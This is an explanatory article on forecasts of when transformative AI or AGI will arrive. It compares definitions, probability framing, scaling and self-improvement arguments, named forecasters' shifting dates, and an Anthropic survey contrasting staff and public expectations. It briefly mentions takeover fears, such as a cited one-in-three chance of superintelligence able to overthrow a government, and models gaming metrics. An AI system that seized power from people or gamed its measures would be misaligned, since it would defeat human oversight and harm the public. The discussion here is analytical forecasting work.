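# Who expects transformative AI soon, who does not, and whether the split follows who builds the models

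## What does it mean to expect transformative AI soon?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people expect it within a few years, while others think it is decades away or doubt that AI will ever have an effect that large. People commonly assume that the first group works at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that most other people belong to the second. This assumption is hard to test, partly because two people who both say "soon" may be forecasting different events with different degrees of confidence, and may feel differently about the result.

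### Four events with four dates

The most familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. More exact definitions differ, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" conveys little unless the speaker defines the term. OpenAI's charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the test batteries that psychologists give people to score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several like it, arguing that human thinking is not itself general. According to Scientific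 American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists hold that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already qualify as AGI.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker at the Open Philanthropy Project, wanted a term that avoided most comparisons with the human mind. His 2016 paper, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests is whether AI can do, unaided and at about the same cost as human workers, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. But he also allowed for AI that lacks many human abilities and still transforms the world, for example by reading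 the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments so well that science speeds up several times over. Conversely, a company might have AGI for years before the economy changes noticeably.

The remaining two terms come from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked separately about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. For both, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An older definition of HLMI requires only AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so dates from different surveys may not be comparable even when both ask about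 HLMI.

Suppose an engineer is asked in late 2026 for the year by which she thinks each event is as likely as not to have happened. For AGI she says 2030, because she sees models improving at work that people do on a computer. For transformative AI she says 2037, because factories, hospitals and ministries have to reorganise before the economy changes much. Her date for HLMI is 2045, because "every task" includes wiring a new house, and a robot must do it more cheaply than an electrician. She puts full automation of labour at 2048, because she thinks a surgeon's job is somewhat more than a list of tasks. These answers are consistent, but a newspaper could accurately report that she expects human-level machines in about four years or in more than twenty.

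A forecaster's date can depend on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, would arrive by 2028. He put "full AGI", which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

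The engineer can defend a three-year gap between HLMI and full automation. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the gap was 69 years. Respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task ought to be able to do nearly every job, so the wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions ruled out that reading, but some respondents may have made the same assumption.

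### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only the year by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. Someone with short timelines puts that year within about five years, and someone with long timelines puts it more than about fifteen years away.

A single year leaves out much of a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027, only about four years after the survey, and 50% in 2047. "Researchers expect HLMI in 2047" is a fair summary of the midpoint, but it omits the one-in-ten chance that HLMI arrives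 by 2027.

Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and another gives it 50%. Both think AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, and neither would be astonished if it hadn't arrived by then, so calling the first a sceptic and the second a believer would overstate their disagreement. If 2030 passes without AGI, the result will favour the first person's forecast by a factor of only 1.6, because the first gave that outcome 80% and the second gave it 50%.

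They may also act alike. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 10 units if AGI came by 2030. It is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so both people should take it. If it cost 3 units, the break-even point would be 30%, and only the second person would go ahead. Much of the practical disagreement about timelines is confined to choices like the second, where the break-even point falls between the two forecasts.

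In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about dates. That estimate was enough for him to plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for his organisation that year.

### Four beliefs that people run together

People can expect capable AI soon without expecting it to spread soon. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so its rapid adoption is weaker evidence against a similar delay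 for AI than it may seem. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey study from Anthropic, treats it as an open question whether people in this debate disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how fast the improvements will reach the economy.

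The third belief is that the results will be good, and the fourth is that they will be dangerous. A person can hold both. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

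People who expect transformative AI soon may be hopeful or fearful about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, explaining that he resigned from Anthropic because both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still.) Coxon appears to agree with the companies about where the technology is heading but disagree with their decision to pursue it. People who think AGI is a long way off may also be fearful, since a system that falls well short of general intelligence could still help someone to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

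### Builders and everyone else

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general models, and builders are the people they employ. Which firms count is partly a matter of judgement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) applies the label only to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That leaves out Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff are largely missing from the evidence on this question.

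University researchers are the closest comparison group to the builders, because they have the same training and often use the same methods but don't work on the largest models. Forecasters specialize in estimating probabilities. The best known are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy, mostly on political and economic events. Economists study growth and employment, and usually forecast AI's effects rather than its first appearance in a laboratory. That difference alone would make their dates later. The public's views come from opinion polls.

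Many people don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, seven worked at frontier companies and nine at universities, but four had left a frontier company, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Former staff like Coxon no longer draw a salary from the company, so they may have the builders' information without all of their incentives. But they are not a random sample of their old colleagues, since some left because they disagreed.

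Company staff who do no research raise the opposite difficulty. Anthropic's internal poll in August 2026 had 1,334 respondents, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and a company of that size employs lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as scientists. The non-research staff use the models daily and work alongside the people who build them, but their answers are weak evidence of how technical knowledge affects forecasts. The category "AI researchers" is mixed too. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, where both company scientists and professors publish.

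The groups also talk to each other. Karnofsky formed his 2016 estimate partly in long discussions with a few technical friends, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Forecasts by funders and builders may therefore be less independent than they appear.

### How the split arose

AI research took shape at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many attendees predicted machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. By 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking the field's assumptions. In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Another boom in the 1980s also ended in a collapse of funding. Researchers call these collapses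 AI winters, and after them many kept to narrow problems with measurable results.

Those who still wanted to build general intelligence needed a name for it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he was preparing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". By then AI researchers already disagreed about how soon it would arrive. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares published predictions of human-level AI made since 2000. The median date was 2033 among people working on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The predictions were made over at least a dozen years, and people who publish a date are probably unusual, but the 18-year difference between the two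 groups of AI researchers is large. Frontier AI companies can explain little of it, because they barely existed for much of that period.

Companies then began employing people who held what had been a minority belief in universities. Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $500 million. By 2016 OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion, and in its 2018 charter the company said it would try to build AGI directly. Not every industry researcher shared the belief. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in those years that AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away. OpenAI's 2026 principles put less emphasis than before on a future AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

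### AI in December 2026

In early December 2026 the strongest AI models worked as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. They often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the testing organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, had about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Agents could also take a research project from idea through experiments to written paper, although *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes their effect on the efficiency of frontier AI research as still unclear. Much of this was invisible to ordinary users. VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the technology as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory" in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a September column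 for the news site Axios.

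## What do the two sides disagree about, and who stands on each?

People can agree on what the models of December 2026 can do and still differ by decades on when they expect transformative AI. They disagree mostly about four questions: whether present methods are enough, whether AI that does AI research will set off runaway improvement, how long the economy will take to absorb what the models can do, and which event counts as AGI when someone gives a date for it. Several of the best-known people in this debate are on the fast side of one question and the slow side of another.

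### Are present methods enough?

Scaling means improving models mainly by using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods. Amodei is its best-known advocate, and in March 2025 his company, Anthropic, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which was sceptical of the forecast, says Anthropic meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

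Their best argument is the record so far. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Weaknesses that critics had called fundamental kept shrinking as models grew. But how well this record supports their case depends on what counts as "broadly the same methods". Since late 2024 companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, and much of the gain in mathematics and coding seems to come from it. Advocates of scaling count this as more of the same, but critics can fairly count it as a new idea, in which case the record shows that new ideas were necessary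 and arrived quickly.

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and left at the end of 2025 to start a company, is the most prominent critic. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, even though that text would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read. Much of what the child learns by seeing, such as how a cup behaves when you push it off a table, is never written down.

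LeCun also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and nothing ever brings it back, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. The formula is correct, but its assumption that nothing brings the answer back has proved false. Models run the code they have written and try something else when it breaks, and agents now finish jobs that take far more than 5,000 tokens. The argument about physical experience has held up better, since proving a theorem in number theory is little evidence that a model understands physical objects such as cups.

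François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras while at Google, objects to how people measure progress. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a model that passes an exam after training on a million similar questions has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence. He designed coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on them in December 2024. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance, made harder puzzles, and by the summer of 2025 had cut his estimate for AGI from ten years to about five. So someone can believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI fairly soon, if they think the missing ideas will turn up soon.

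Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving programme, expected a longer wait. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents forgot what people taught them and were poor at operating a computer. He also considered reinforcement learning wasteful, because it scores a long solution only once, at the end, and gives every step the same credit or blame. At Tesla, he said, getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as getting to 90%, and so did getting from 99% to 99.9%. Agents have become much better at using computers since then, so that criticism is out of date. His point about reliability doesn't depend on any one model's weaknesses, and it applies most to work where a rare mistake has serious consequences.

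In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack a basic ability to learn on the job, and he still thinks GPT-6 can't do his video editor's work. Yet he expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at everything, by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon be good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing.

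### Will AI research run away with itself?

Whether recursive self-improvement gathers speed or peters out depends on how fast AI research gets harder.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. The easy discoveries are made first, so suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third just under seven. If this pattern could continue forever, all the doublings would fit into four years, though something physical would stop it well before that. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

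Limited computing power changes the calculation, because researchers test ideas by training models and a company has only so many chips. If doubling AI's ability makes research only 1.3 times as fast, because the rest of the time is spent waiting for experiments, then progress slows even in the favourable case, with the second doubling taking nearly 14 months and the third 16.

The case for a runaway loop rests on the claim that AI research is the kind of work models are already good at. In pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, researchers measure progress by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, which a program can check. Patel adds that discoveries in the field tend to generalize. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to generate images as well. He also helped fund a study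 with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work, so an AI trained to do research might be able to do it too.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that he had passed over most of the difficulty, which lies in choosing a measure that a model can't game. Someone has to turn a vague aim such as "good judgement" into a number before a machine can raise it. Patel has a good answer for pre-training. His other proposed measures, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, are sensible, but it isn't obvious that raising them would produce the general ability he wants.

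People in the field call the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing "research taste", and many of them think it is the main thing companies still need humans for. It matters more when chips are scarce, because an AI that proposes many mediocre experiments doesn't help a company that can run only a few of them.

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September 2026 that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam is a futurist who is not usually pessimistic about technology. He is known for expecting solar power and batteries to take off early, and he acknowledges that he could be underestimating AI as other forecasters have. His November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real research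 tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at spending. Noahpinion reports that they found AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a different objection in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that humans will keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to write down. As a precedent, he cites programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but they ship software only moderately faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers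 ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but Narayanan thinks that number measures the wrong thing. Anthropic itself says full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

### Kokotajlo against Erdil

On 27 November 2026 Patel published a conversation between two people who disagree about this loop. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives their odds on an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, so the one who now works at a company building the models has the longer timeline.

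Erdil traced the gap to what he called the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, by using them better, until it made something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he thought the evidence was too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might be 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal, and that weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data to learn anything will "melt away" as it does.

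Kokotajlo's second step is the doubtful one. The evidence for it is an estimate that progress at one company has doubled in speed, but the explosion he describes would need the loop to keep running until progress was many times faster than that. Erdil doesn't rule this out, and a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI within about two years would alarm most people.

Patel had expected an argument, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a good deal. Neither thought the gap in their odds was very important. Both thought the situation was extreme enough on either estimate that the world needs a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence safe will take a treaty. They disagreed about pausing, which Erdil thought was premature and Kokotajlo and his colleagues had called for across the industry earlier that month. They also disagreed about how AI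 systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and about how much comfort to take from current models being mostly pleasant. That last disagreement is not about dates, and it may explain more of their difference over pausing than the odds do.

Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

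Erdil's timeline has shortened too. In an earlier podcast from the research group Epoch AI, his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That milestone is probably easier to reach than an economy in which machines do all the work, since such an economy would surely grow faster than 5%. If so, his timeline has shortened by at least fifteen years.

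Paul Christiano, who invented the training method that turned language models into usable assistants and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed than Kokotajlo. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such near-term fears as unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

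Many company staff agree with Erdil. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, noted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that his colleague David Holtz and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind had both criticized the evidence behind the November alarm. Ball thinks people have begun to treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger, though the field has long done this. Ball and Krier work on policy, so they are builders only in a loose sense. Nathan Lambert has more direct experience, having trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction cancels part of each gain. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) suspects that the culture of the San Francisco companies amplifies any worry about AI.

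### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Press reports have said that Kokotajlo abandoned his 2027 forecast and then returned to it. His group's posts are more consistent if you separate the milestones they refer to. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to meet a higher standard, which is that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

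| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 as the most likely year | *AI 2027* |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (median) | AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
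| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

The first row comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The most likely year in a forecast like this is usually earlier than the 50% date, because the forecast has a long tail of later years. In January 2026 newspapers reported that the group had moved its forecasts back, to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that his estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out and had since moved a little later. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his reply from The Guardian in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

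Both accounts have some merit. The group had built a new model, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. But that is a comparison of two models, and Kokotajlo's own median at about that time was late 2029, moving to mid-2028 three months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further shortening in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

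The big change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Eli Lifland moved his forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, using METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

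People whose model fails that badly should change their minds, but it is harder to judge by how much, because METR's own range ran from 1.3 to 3 times and Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from the public report. Naam was looking at OpenAI and Google, which had released data that Anthropic hadn't. Each side may be right about the companies it has looked at. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

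### How long does the economy take?

In April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published the main statement of the opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to matter about as much as those technologies. They reject treating AI as something like a new species.

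Their argument starts from the gap between an invention and its effects, which they divide into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates this with programming. The language model is the method, the AI code editor is the product, individuals making simple apps are the early adopters, and the last stage might be software that adapts itself to each user. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a better model eases only some of them. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis, for example, has to find out how often it fails on its own patients, decide who is liable and retrain its staff.

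They also distrust adoption figures. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human ability has always depended on tools, so AI working alone should be compared with people working with AI. They expect machines to gain no meaningful lead over trained humans in forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more of people's work to consist of specifying what it should do and supervising it. They would put many of the safeguards outside the model, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning many institutions that can absorb shocks, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because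 those companies would become single points of failure.

In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, partly to correct readers who had taken a disappointing model release as support for its argument. Their timelines are long because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. They don't consider themselves sceptics, and place their view of AI's effect on jobs towards the aggressive end of economists' expectations. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

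This makes the thesis hard to test. If it holds however good the models get, only a fast change in the economy would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that the economy is what they set out to predict. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

*Lab vs. Life*, on the blog Second Thoughts, locates the weak point by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and was better than any human in history within about three hours. Waymo's cars took twenty years of work because each stage needed painstaking trials on real roads. Normal technologies develop as Waymo's cars did. If much of AI's progress can happen inside a data centre, as AlphaZero's did, the early stages could pass very quickly, and society would then have to deal with something much stronger than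 the product it was still learning to use.

Narayanan has softened his position somewhat. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway because the obstacles lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers, he said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the disagreement about the economy now depends more on the disagreement about research than it did.

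Some builders also tend to expect gradual economic change. Karpathy told Patel that he expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich countries have had for generations, as computers and mobile phones did. Amodei is much more optimistic, and wrote in a 2024 essay that AI might pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. But the essay also discusses the limits at length, including the time needed for experiments on living things and clinical trials. He and Narayanan disagree about how restrictive those limits are.

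Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has estimated the delay between AGI and its widespread use. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that point, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. The delay could be short if a sufficiently capable AI organises its own adoption, or long if regulation gets in the way and AI isn't capable enough to overcome it. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs once they had become invaluable, and Alexander thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Together, his two median estimates imply that AI will do half of all knowledge work in the mid-2040s, a surprisingly late date given his part in *AI 2027*.

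### Do they mean the same thing by AGI?

Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for the automation of all work. This difference in definition explains a large part of the thirteen-year gap, but they also disagree about the one event to which both assign odds, AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%.

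Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including the creation of a particular AI system, its first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Someone who expects humans to lose control soon after the system is created will treat its creation date as the only one that matters, while someone who expects decades of adaptation won't much care about that date.

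Others doubt that AGI is a useful term. Earlier in 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared four definitions and concluded that current AI met none of them, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AGI is not a milestone" argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, according to the summary in their list of essays, *At a glance*. They suspect that we might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact. LeCun co-wrote the paper on specialization, which rejects AGI as a goal because human intelligence isn't general either.

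Legg and Hassabis, the two DeepMind founders, give dates for different versions of AGI. Legg has become more confident about what he calls minimal AGI. In November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Hassabis sets a higher bar, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years. Their views are closer than their dates suggest.

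Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, said in August 2025 that a reasonable bet was that AGI would arrive in five to twenty years, or between 2030 and 2045. He had previously thought it would take 30 to 50 years. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, gave the same five-to-twenty-year range for human-level AI in 2023, which puts it between 2028 and 2043. Erdil's date of 2040 falls within both ranges.

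Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks that underlies today's models. Bengio, who has spent his career mainly in a university, thinks human-level AI could be very close. LeCun, who ran research at a company that trains frontier models, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach.

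## How far apart are AI company staff and the public?

The people quoted most often in this debate are well known partly for their unusual views, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary employees of AI companies think. Some of the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 asked its own staff and a large sample of American adults mostly the same questions about AI. The staff expected far more from AI by 2030 than the public did, but the two groups nearly agreed about what it could already do.

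### Two polls, mostly the same questions

Sacher and colleagues published the results in October. The polling company Morning Consult had surveyed 10,980 adults, and Anthropic had surveyed 1,334 employees across all its departments. The main question asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, regardless of whether any company would use it that way. Other questions covered how widely people will use AI, how much it will do without supervision, how much time it will save, and how long people who have to change occupation will take to find new work.

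*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study and its appendix, describes differences between the polls that affect the comparison. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, so the sample leaves out anyone who doesn't use the internet. The researchers weighted the adults' answers, but not the staff's, to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Weighting can't correct for other ways in which people who sign up to answer surveys are unusual.

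Staff could skip a question, but only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of adults did so, depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those answers. The published percentages for the public describe only people who had an opinion. If 21% of adults had no view on the Nobel question, the 39% who expected such a discovery by 2030 would be only about 31% of everyone Morning Consult asked. But even if every undecided person had said yes, the figure would have been only 52%, compared with 91% among staff, so dropping the undecided answers can't have produced a gap that large.

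### Agreement about the present

About a quarter of staff and about a quarter of the public thought that current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this in 2027, within about sixteen months of the poll, compared with 38% of the public.

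| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a scientific study from design to publication today | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over 50% |
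| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those using AI at work) | 59% |
| Growth of US GDP in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Company staff and the public gave strikingly similar answers overall about what AI can do today, but their reasons may differ. An employee may say no after watching an agent fail at an experiment, and a shop assistant may say no without ever having tried one. The two groups were closest on the hardest tasks, so they presumably differed more on the easy ones, where ordinary users have the most experience. Still, if the public simply didn't know what AI can do, you'd expect its answers about today to be much lower than the staff's as well, and on the hard tasks they weren't.

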